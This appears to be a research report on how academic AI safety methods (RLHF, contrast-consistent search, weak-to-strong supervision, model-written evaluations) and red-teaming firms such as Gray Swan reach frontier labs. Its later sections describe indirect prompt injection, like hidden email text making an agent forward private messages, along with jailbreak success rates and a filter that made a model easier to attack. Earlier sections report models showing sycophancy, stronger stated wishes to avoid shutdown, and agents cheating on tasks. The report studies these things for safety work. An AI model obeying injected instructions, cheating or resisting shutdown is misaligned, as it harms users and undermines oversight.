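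The trend has since partly reversed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 shares at 63 percent for industry and 32 percent for academia. Companies didn't hire fewer people: they took 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024. Over the same two years, the number going into academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. (The report also gives industry shares of 77 percent for 2022 and 65 percent for 2024. Those percentages are higher because they leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.)

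These numbers are only a rough guide to the route into frontier labs. The 2022 figures come from the 182 departments that replied, out of 297 surveyed. "Industry" also includes banks, carmakers and other companies that hire AI researchers, and the survey doesn't record how many graduates work on safety.

Higher pay explains much of why doctoral students join AI companies. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reported that PhDs in corporate research could make as much as five times a professor's salary. Professors averaged $155,000 a year, so five times that would be about $775,000. A doctoral student might live on a stipend of $40,000. One star student at the University of Chicago, who had no professional experience, dropped out of the doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Stanford's figures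 don't include that student because they count only people who graduate.

### Learning from human preferences before 2017

Learning from human preferences has probably spread further through the labs than any other safety method. It addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A programmer has to define that reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot scrambling an egg, because the programmer has to express "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensors. If the definition is slightly wrong, the robot may collect plenty of reward and still scramble the egg badly.

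People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define or demonstrate it. Academics had been using this fact for years. At the University of Texas at Austin, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, a system that learned to predict a human trainer's feedback. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked people to compare whole runs of a program's behaviour. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used a system that asked about short segments instead, though a simulated person supplied the answers.

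The tasks were small. Akrour's group, for instance, worked on simple discrete problems and on continuous ones with only four degrees of freedom. The group assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Teaching a program a complicated skill would also have taken far too much human time, since reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### Paul Christiano and the 2017 paper

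Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. His doctoral research was on algorithms and the theory of learning, and as a student he also wrote about AI systems that choose whatever action a person would approve of. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several others, including Dario Amodei, who would be his colleague at OpenAI.

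*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) presented a way to get much more training out of each human comparison. Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI or gave it as their affiliation, and Jan Leike was one of those at DeepMind. Their system trained two neural networks. One controlled a robot or played a game. The other, the reward model, learned to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and supplied the first network's reward.

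If $r(a)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to clip $a$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip $a$ a total of 2 and clip $b$ a total of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will choose $a$. If the person chooses $a$, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, and training changes the model little. If the person chooses $b$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training then lowers $r(a)$ and raises $r(b)$, and the gradient is nearly three times as large as it would have been, in the opposite direction, if the person had chosen $a$.

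The prediction depends only on the difference between the total rewards. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71. This assumption matters more when the model is nearly certain, because it stops a single careless click from causing a very large correction.

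Statisticians have known the formula as the Bradley–Terry model since 1952. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

Contractors with no knowledge of the system watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to compare them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable program trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to passing a car even when it hadn't yet passed one.

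In the most memorable result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, though nobody had written a reward function for the task. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 for the computing, so the cost of human time was no longer the obstacle.

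### From backflips to chatbots, and what Christiano brought

To apply the method to a language model, researchers have people compare two written replies to the same prompt instead of clips. A reward model learns to predict people's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that score well. Christiano and other OpenAI researchers tried this on text in 2019. In 2022, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues called the method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT.

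Most of this method was already in print, so it's misleading to say that a Berkeley student carried it to OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. They also used published reinforcement learning algorithms, mostly with settings that other researchers had already found to work. They described their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which took skills and computers that the two companies had.

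While scaling it up, they gained some practical know-how of the kind that often goes unwritten. For example, the comparisons have to continue throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. But the team tested this and several other design choices by removing them one at a time, and published the results, so people outside the team could learn about the Pong problem from the paper.

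Christiano himself seems to have brought something more like a research agenda, with a reason for a lab to care about learning from human judgement and a view of where it might lead. This can matter a great deal, since the academic papers had been available for years without any lab using their methods to train its largest models. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have done so without him, because Leike and Amodei had their own interest in the problem.

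Researchers did later carry the method from one company to another. Amodei and Tom Brown, another of the 2017 researchers, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which was using RLHF on its own models by 2022. Leike moved to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. By then the method was so well documented that any competent lab could use it, and academics had devised a simpler version, direct preference optimisation, that needs no separate reward model.

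### Collin Burns and the search for what a model believes

In RLHF, a person can reward a true answer only if they can tell that it's true. If raters share a mistaken belief, training may teach a model to repeat it.

Collin Burns worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which he wrote with Berkeley colleagues, describes a way to look for what a model represents as true without asking people for correct answers. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". CCS runs the model on both versions and records its internal activity for each. It then trains a probe, a small program that turns this activity into a probability that the answer is correct.

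The probe has no labels to learn from, so it relies on logic. If $p^+$ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" version, they should add up to 1. CCS therefore minimises

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalises inconsistency. Without the second, the probe could satisfy the rule by answering 0.5 to everything. That answer gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while a more decisive pair such as 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, even though those two numbers don't quite add up to 1.

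But any feature that is present in one version of each pair and absent in the other will satisfy the same rule as truth. CCS removes the most obvious one, the word "Yes" itself, by averaging before it trains the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature needn't be knowledge either. Researchers at Google DeepMind had demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). When they added the opinion of an invented character called Alice to the text, the probe could detect her opinion instead. CCS was also one of the methods in which Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found basic failures with negated statements.

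Those DeepMind tests included the company's own language model, Chinchilla, so a lab that had never hired Burns was using the method in its research. DeepMind needed only the paper to run the method and find out what was wrong with it.

### What OpenAI's weak-to-strong study found

By December 2023, Burns was at OpenAI and was listed first among the twelve researchers on the weak-to-strong study. The team wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models much more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet for the cases people worry about most, so the team had a small model supervise a large one as an analogy.

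They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to establish a ceiling. The measure of success, performance gap recovered, is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

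Suppose the small supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right and the large model gets 90 percent when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, a PGR of 0.5. If it copied the supervisor exactly, including the errors, its PGR would be 0.

The student models almost always did better than their supervisors, but the results varied a great deal by task. On 22 sets of language questions, training the largest model on labels from the smallest recovered about 25 percent of the gap. The team then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. This raised the figure to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, but training in stages helped, with each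 model supervising a slightly larger one.

The task closest to real safety work was predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. On this task, the student models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the performance gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They offered their improvements as proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in products. The methods were adopted in research, using OpenAI's own models and some of its private data.

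Burns and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the better results would carry over to people supervising superhuman models. The large models were trained on a huge amount of human writing, which may have included work of the quality they were supposed to produce. A superhuman model wouldn't have this help. It might also be better at predicting what a human supervisor would say than the large models were at predicting a small model's mistakes.

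Later work has mostly tried to explain why the student can beat its teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) distinguishes between the student correcting its teacher's errors and doing well on kinds of examples that the teacher left unlabelled. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets mathematical limits on the gain. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student mustn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. The OpenAI team had already seen the effect of training too long. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had gone through the data once.

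CCS doesn't appear in the main weak-to-strong experiments. The confidence term looks a little like the second half of the CCS loss, since both discourage a model from giving uncertain answers, but the OpenAI paper traces it to a 2004 technique for learning from partly labelled data. Burns brought with him from Berkeley the question of how to get at something a model already knows when nobody can check its answers. At OpenAI, he could study it with models of very different sizes, up to GPT-4. The team released code for the experiment, which let academics without access to GPT-4 work on smaller versions of the problem.

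### Ethan Perez and tests written by models

Ethan Perez, who moved from New York University to Anthropic, provides the closest match between a student's earlier method and a lab's later use of it, although the method didn't quite come from the university.

Perez's internship at DeepMind, while he was a doctoral student at NYU, led to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), written with DeepMind colleagues. People had usually written test questions for harmful behaviour by hand, which is slow and limits the tests to what the writers think of. Perez and his colleagues used one language model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and another program to flag offensive replies, and they found tens of thousands.

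Perez joined Anthropic the same year. In December, he and his colleagues there published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which extended the idea from offensive replies to a model's apparent opinions and goals. To test for a wish to avoid being shut down, for example, they had a language model write some statements that someone with this wish would agree with and some that they would reject. They used a model to filter out poor examples, then asked the model being tested which statements it agreed with. They produced 154 sets of questions. People who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels.

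The tests showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own views back to them, a tendency called sycophancy. They also showed that more RLHF training could make some things worse, in particular by making models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. RLHF is designed to align models with what people want, but it was producing statements that most people would find worrying. Hand-written tests might have taken much longer to reveal this. However, a model's agreement with a written statement is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act. A model that writes tests may also have the same blind spots as the model being tested, especially if they had similar training.

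This meets the standard for adoption in research. The general procedure was in print before Anthropic used it, Perez worked on both versions, and both use a model to write the tests in bulk and software to do most of the checking. Anthropic could also have learned the method from the DeepMind paper, but Perez had already spent months finding out which prompts produced varied questions and which kept producing the same one. A new team would have had to learn this for itself, so Perez's experience probably helps explain why the second paper followed so quickly.

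NYU's share of the credit is harder to settle. It trained Perez and left him free to take the internship, but DeepMind, not NYU, had the 280-billion-parameter chatbot he attacked.

### Internships, residencies and fellowships

An internship like Perez's also lets a lab and a student try each other out before either commits. An intern usually stays for a few months and then returns to the doctorate. A residency pays a salary to someone who may have no background in AI, such as a physicist who wants to change fields. OpenAI's residency lasts six months and can lead to a permanent job. Fellows typically receive a stipend, computing resources and a mentor for a research project, without becoming employees.

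Working with a doctoral student tells a lab much more than an interview would, because its researchers can see whether the student chooses sensible experiments and notices when a result is too good to be true. Joining a lab team may be the student's only way to work on a frontier model. The student also learns the lab's tools and habits and may take some of this back to the university, so tacit knowledge can pass in both directions.

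Few programmes publish how many participants they hire. Anthropic has reported that more than 40 percent of the first group in its safety research fellowship later joined the company full time. That's a high rate for a programme of only a few months. But Anthropic picked the fellows from a large pool of applicants and might have hired some of them anyway, so this doesn't mean that the fellowship made them employable.

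Internships make it harder to tell when a method moved from a university to a lab. A method that a student develops during an internship may reach the lab before the student takes a job there, and well before the paper appears. The paper will probably list both a university and a company, so a count of university methods and a count of company methods could each reasonably include it.

### Fewer junior posts at Anthropic

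Doctoral students' route into lab teams may now be narrowing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its AI agents took on more work. According to passages of the study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of existing technical staff. In an April survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

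Those proportions come from a company that was growing very fast. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61 to 56 percent. If it had begun with 100 employees, about 61 would have been technical, 13 of them junior. After tripling to 300, it would have had 168 technical employees, about 24 of them junior. This calculation is rough because the published figures cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that Anthropic had more junior technical staff than before. However, advertisements for junior posts have dropped particularly sharply since December 2025, and many of the juniors now on the staff may have arrived before then.

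Anthropic's managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation. Jack Clark, one of its founders, similarly says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the reason for hiring more experienced people is that the "returns on intuition" have grown. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that one employee said demand for performance engineers, who make software run faster, had changed almost overnight.

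Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this story because it sells the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers told the *Guardian* they doubted the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of a possible stock market listing. The general direction is still plausible. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024.

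It's less clear how the fall in junior hiring affects people with doctorates. An engineer straight from a first degree and a researcher who has spent five years on one technique are both new to the job market, but a lab may hire them at different grades. If Anthropic classes most new PhDs as mid-level, the fall could barely affect them. We can't tell yet from Stanford's figures, because they end in 2024, before Anthropic's managers started to cut back.

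Students who have already shown good judgement, as Perez and Burns had, should find it easier to join a lab than those whose main strength is carrying out someone else's plan. Internships and fellowships may become more important, since they let students show judgement on a lab's own problems. Students whose supervisors have contacts at a lab would also have an advantage.

Those who do get in may find it harder to pass on what they know. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* research, some employees reported fewer chances for mentoring and collaboration because people now take their questions to Claude first. One said junior colleagues came with questions less often. Such conversations are one of the main ways people share unwritten knowledge, including when a newcomer who knows a method well explains it to colleagues who have only read the paper.

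## What reaches developers through safety companies that academics founded?

A lab can also buy an academic's method from a company the academic founded. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for weaknesses, is the best publicly documented example. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it with Andy Zou, a doctoral student there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it to test models before release, and system cards include some of the numerical results, which makes its work easier to check than that of most academics whom labs hire.

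### How a university result became a product

In 2023 Kolter's team developed automated tests of language models' safeguards and showed that the tests could get past them. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that the team got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes. Any developer could read about the weakness for free. But a published attack goes out of date once developers have trained their models to resist it, so somebody has to look for new attacks every few months to find out whether the next model is safe. Companies can charge for this repeated work, which earns a university group little credit.

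Gray Swan collects new attacks through contests on its Arena website, where members of the public compete for prize money by trying to make models break their rules. The contests have produced more than a million recorded attacks, according to Link (2026) in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. The attacks help train two products, Shade and Cygnal. Shade automatically attacks a customer's model. Cygnal is a runtime filter that monitors a customer's AI system and blocks anything that breaks rules the customer has written.

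When Gray Swan opened its first red teaming contest in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots, and contestants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models have since become much harder to fool and that many now work as agents. Reading web pages and email exposes these agents to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, hidden text in an email might tell the agent to forward a month of private messages. A user who asked only for a summary of the inbox may get a normal one while the agent forwards the messages.

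Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for an autumn 2026 contest on these attacks. Gray Swan also runs private contests for labs, where vetted participants sometimes work on models without guardrails. The participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so some of what the labs learn from Gray Swan never becomes public.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, reports that 4,508 people took part in a more general contest in November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The contest involved far fewer people than the "over 23,000 red teamers" in the network that the company describes in *Research-First AI Security*.

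Investors put $40 million into the company in May 2026. By then it had more than 20 customers, including businesses outside AI development. It had also built Cygnal into the systems of Snowflake, a data company whose investment arm joined the funding round. In the announcement, the company claimed that 11 recent system cards for frontier models had cited it. Link names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as developers of some of those models but doesn't list the cards. A citation count also gives one table row the same weight as several pages of results, so it's worth looking at what particular cards report.

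### What Anthropic's card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) contains results from two kinds of Gray Swan test. One is a fixed benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the attacks contestants had submitted and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios, such as making an agent destroy data or send money to the wrong person. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers helped create the benchmark.

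The main measure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, with a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38 percent of the time and 100 would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The reported figure for 100 is much lower, which suggests that the model was easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, and that an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

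Fable 5.1 did far better on the 2026 benchmark, with 0.1 percent for one attempt and 1.0 percent for 15. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent for 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. (The benchmark has changed since 2025, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 isn't an exact measurement.)

The other kind of test uses Shade, which improves its attacks by trying them. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on a set of scenarios, then runs it against the newest ones in the same scenarios. In coding tasks, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The results are very different from those of the fixed benchmark.

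| Gray Swan test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade, computer use, share of attempts | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Shade, coding, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger version of Shade, coding, share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| The same, with Anthropic's injection filters on | 12.80% | 18.21% |

The low rate in the first row and the high rate in the fourth are both misleading on their own. Contestants designed the fixed attacks in the first row for other models. The stronger version of Shade in the fourth row practised on the same scenarios used in the test and could keep trying, which real attackers usually can't do without someone noticing. Anthropic describes this as a stress test and doesn't expect such rates in ordinary use. That seems fair, but a determined attacker with a copy of the target's setup could get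 closer to Shade's position than to the contestants'.

Tests with Shade also revealed a problem with a filter in Fable 5.1 that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, the older model answered 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response. Shade succeeded in 9.77 percent of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 again came through the older model. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse but had made the product more vulnerable to another. On the fixed benchmark, the handover made no noticeable difference.

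Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. This is the clearest public link between a Gray Swan test and a change to a lab's product, though the change was only planned when the card came out.

### What Meta's report adds

Meta used a different Gray Swan test, ART (agent red teaming). In May 2025, Gray Swan's *Latest News* described an agent red-teaming contest it had run with the UK AI Security Institute as the largest public evaluation of its kind. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), single ART attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 6.1 percent against the previous version. They succeeded 0.8 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.1 percent against Claude Opus 4.8.

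Meta evidently did a lot of work on robustness between the two versions, and Gray Swan's test may have been one of several reasons for it. Besides the twentyfold improvement on that test, Muse Spark improved about seventeenfold on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that didn't come from Gray Swan, and about fiftyfold on a test of whether people can talk the model into giving harmful answers.

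Developers can also use academic tests without a startup's help. For the first Muse Spark model, Meta used PropensityBench, which University of Maryland researchers developed with Scale AI, a data company in which Meta is a major investor. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* presents this as a sign of how much academic research matters to developers. A lab can run a test like this itself, but it needs Gray Swan for unpublished attacks.

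Both system cards meet the standard for adoption, since they name the supplier and report results for models that the public uses. By that measure, Gray Swan's tests have gone further than Grosse's influence functions, which Anthropic tried only on research models. But the tests differ somewhat from the Carnegie Mellon method. The 2023 research was about chatbots giving forbidden answers, while the 2026 tests are about agents obeying hidden instructions and depend on contest data that the university never had. The founders brought a research agenda and considerable skill from the university, then developed the tests at the company.

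The labs also seem to buy Gray Swan's tests more readily than its filter. The filters that reduced Shade's success rate from 56.87 to 12.80 percent were Anthropic's own. A lab has its own engineers and can see inside its model, so it has less need to buy a filter than a bank or a software company does.

### What a supplier can and can't see

An outside company can run the same attacks on competing labs' models and publish the comparison. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on 78 models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In November, Gray Swan reported that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent. Google DeepMind had helped pay for a Gray Swan contest weeks earlier, so being a customer evidently doesn't keep a lab's bad results off the tracker. An Anthropic employee who found the same weakness in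 a Google model could also publish the finding, but readers would have more reason to question the motive.

The disadvantage is that outside companies have less access to the model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking filters on, because more capable models call for tighter security. Testers then see what a user would see, which is useful, but they learn less about the underlying model. The Shade results would also have been very hard to interpret without Anthropic's information about which model had answered each request.

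For earlier cards, Gray Swan mislabelled some runs as "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first. The model had been reasoning, because Anthropic's interface had started to turn this on by default and Gray Swan's tests hadn't explicitly turned it off. Someone on the team that changed the default might have spotted the mistake sooner than an outside company did. Gray Swan found it, and Anthropic published the correction in September.

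Outside suppliers are much better suited to providing testing methods than training methods because they have limited access to a lab's models. Testing a model with Shade only requires sending it inputs and observing what it does. Influence functions require the model's parameters and training data, which labs guard closely, so it's hard to imagine Grosse doing his study as a contractor. The same is true of most methods that change how a model learns.

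Suppliers depend on their customers as well. Jake Flomenberg of Wing Venture Capital, one of the two firms that led Gray Swan's funding round, cited the company's place in system cards as a reason to admire it. The labs write those cards and decide whose tests to include, so a supplier that wants to appear in the next one has some reason to be easy to work with, even if nobody asks it to soften a result. Having more than 20 customers helps Gray Swan, but only a few of them are frontier labs, and those are the names that persuade others to buy. The labs also have alternatives. VentureBeat's comparison of the outside testers that developers name also includes the UK AI Security Institute and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

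### What Virtue AI's customers stood to lose

Virtue AI sold products similar to Gray Swan's until Meta hired its team in June 2026. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, would answer to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, would answer to the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. Neither side disclosed the terms.

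Virtue AI's other customers haven't publicly described the effect on them, so their losses can only be inferred. A runtime guardrail needs regular updates because attackers keep finding ways round it. A customer whose supplier has lost its founders still has the software, but the supplier may have nobody left who can work out why the software has begun to miss attacks. The problem would get worse over months, and a customer might not notice until an attack succeeded.

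The more awkward question for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both worked with Virtue AI, is what the team knew about their models' weaknesses when it joined a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can stop testers from passing on a report, but they will still remember which sorts of attack tend to work, and it would be hard to separate that general experience from a customer's secrets. There's no public evidence that anyone misused such information.

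Investors tend to do better than customers in deals of this kind, and customers usually have no say in them. When Meta hired the team behind Dreamer, a startup for building AI agents, in March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reported that Dreamer's investors would get their money back.

AI developers can stop using these companies, though. In 2025 Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, with members of his team. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* describes the deal. Google, then Scale's largest customer, soon planned to move its work elsewhere, and OpenAI wound down its use of the company. Scale's main business wasn't safety testing, but its customers had a similar reason to worry because they had been giving it confidential material about how they trained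 their models.

Meta kept using outside testers after hiring Virtue AI's team. It published the ART results about two weeks after the hire, and by the time it helped sponsor Gray Swan's contest in October, the recruits had left. Over those few months, the supplier was a more lasting source of safety testing than the people Meta had hired to do it, although one failed hire is weak evidence of how others will turn out.

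### University spin-offs inside larger companies

If a larger company buys the whole startup, customers are less likely to lose the product, because the buyer usually wants to keep selling it. Yaron Singer, a computer science professor at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence with his former student Kojin Oshiba. The company tested AI models and sold a filter called an AI firewall. Cisco, the networking and security company, bought it in 2024 and used its technology in AI Defense, a product it sells to businesses that use AI. The academics' work probably reached many more organisations that way. But most of those organisations use models that somebody else trained, so their use of the product does little to change the models themselves.

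The founders of Invariant Labs, which came out of ETH Zurich, included some of the researchers who created AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Muse Spark improved seventeenfold. They published the benchmark and its code in 2024. Snyk, a company that finds security flaws in software, bought Invariant Labs in 2025, and a year later Meta was still reporting AgentDojo scores. Because the benchmark was public, AI labs could have kept using it even if Snyk had closed the startup right after buying it, though they would have lost a possible supplier.

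Gray Swan keeps the questions in its own benchmarks private so that developers can't train their models on them, since a model that has already seen the questions will look safer than it is. But because the questions are private, the labs would lose those tests if one of them hired away Gray Swan's team or the company closed.

### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024. A month later he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model until OpenAI has addressed the committee's safety concerns. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, suggested that the role of chair might be one of the most important jobs in the technology industry. Kolter is also chief scientist at Gray Swan, and OpenAI is one of its customers.

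The two jobs can conflict. The committee judges whether OpenAI has tested a model well enough, and Gray Swan, the chair's own company, may have done some of that testing. If the committee asked for more outside tests, Gray Swan could profit. OpenAI's staff might hesitate to replace a supplier whose co-founder can delay their next release. Gray Swan also does confidential work for OpenAI's competitors, who have to trust that what it learns about their models won't reach OpenAI's board.

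Gray Swan's public rankings raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in the November contest, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding. There's no sign that the result is wrong. The contestants made the attempts, and Gray Swan says it evaluates models anonymously in its contests, which makes favouritism harder. But because Kolter holds both jobs, a reader who knows about them has to consider whether to trust the figure.

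The argument for having him on the board is that few people know as much about how safeguards fail. He had helped break ChatGPT's safeguards before OpenAI appointed him, and told The Bradford Era, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." A board without such a person might accept weak tests because no member could tell they were weak. OpenAI's competitors also seem to accept the arrangement, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sponsoring Gray Swan's contests two years after he joined the board.

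The documented safeguards are fairly limited. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Gray Swan has since grown and raised $40 million, so he may have much more at stake. It has an independence policy for the evaluations it publishes, but as a supplier, it can't set the rules for when an OpenAI board member should recuse himself.

OpenAI has paid attention to such conflicts in other cases. Kolter's committee replaced one led by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Fortune (2024) interpreted the change as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, in September 2026. The foundation said he would recuse himself because he is also a senior technical adviser elsewhere. If Kolter has made a similar commitment about Gray Swan,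 OpenAI has not publicized it as prominently. A published promise that he will stay out of decisions about Gray Swan's contracts and test results would burden OpenAI very little. Dan Hendrycks, another Gray Swan founder, went further in 2024 and gave up his stake in the company after critics said it conflicted with his work on AI legislation.

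## What do studies of industry say about people and papers as channels?

Hiring looks like a fairly minor channel in the Carnegie Mellon Survey of 1994, the survey economists cite most often on how companies learn about university research.

### The case for papers

*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) reports a survey of managers of industrial research laboratories across US manufacturing. Nearly 1,500 companies replied, according to *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a press release from INFORMS, which published the results. Managers used a four-point scale to rate how important each channel was in bringing research from universities and government laboratories into their own work. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh concluded that the key channels included papers and reports, conferences and meetings, informal exchanges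 of information, and consulting.

*Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001) gives a longer ranking, based on 1,267 responses. Publications came first, followed by informal contact with academics, conferences, consulting, contract research, hires, joint ventures, patents and licences. Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson cite 32 percent as the share of managers who considered consulting important. The share for hires, which covered recent graduates, was presumably smaller, since they ranked two places lower.

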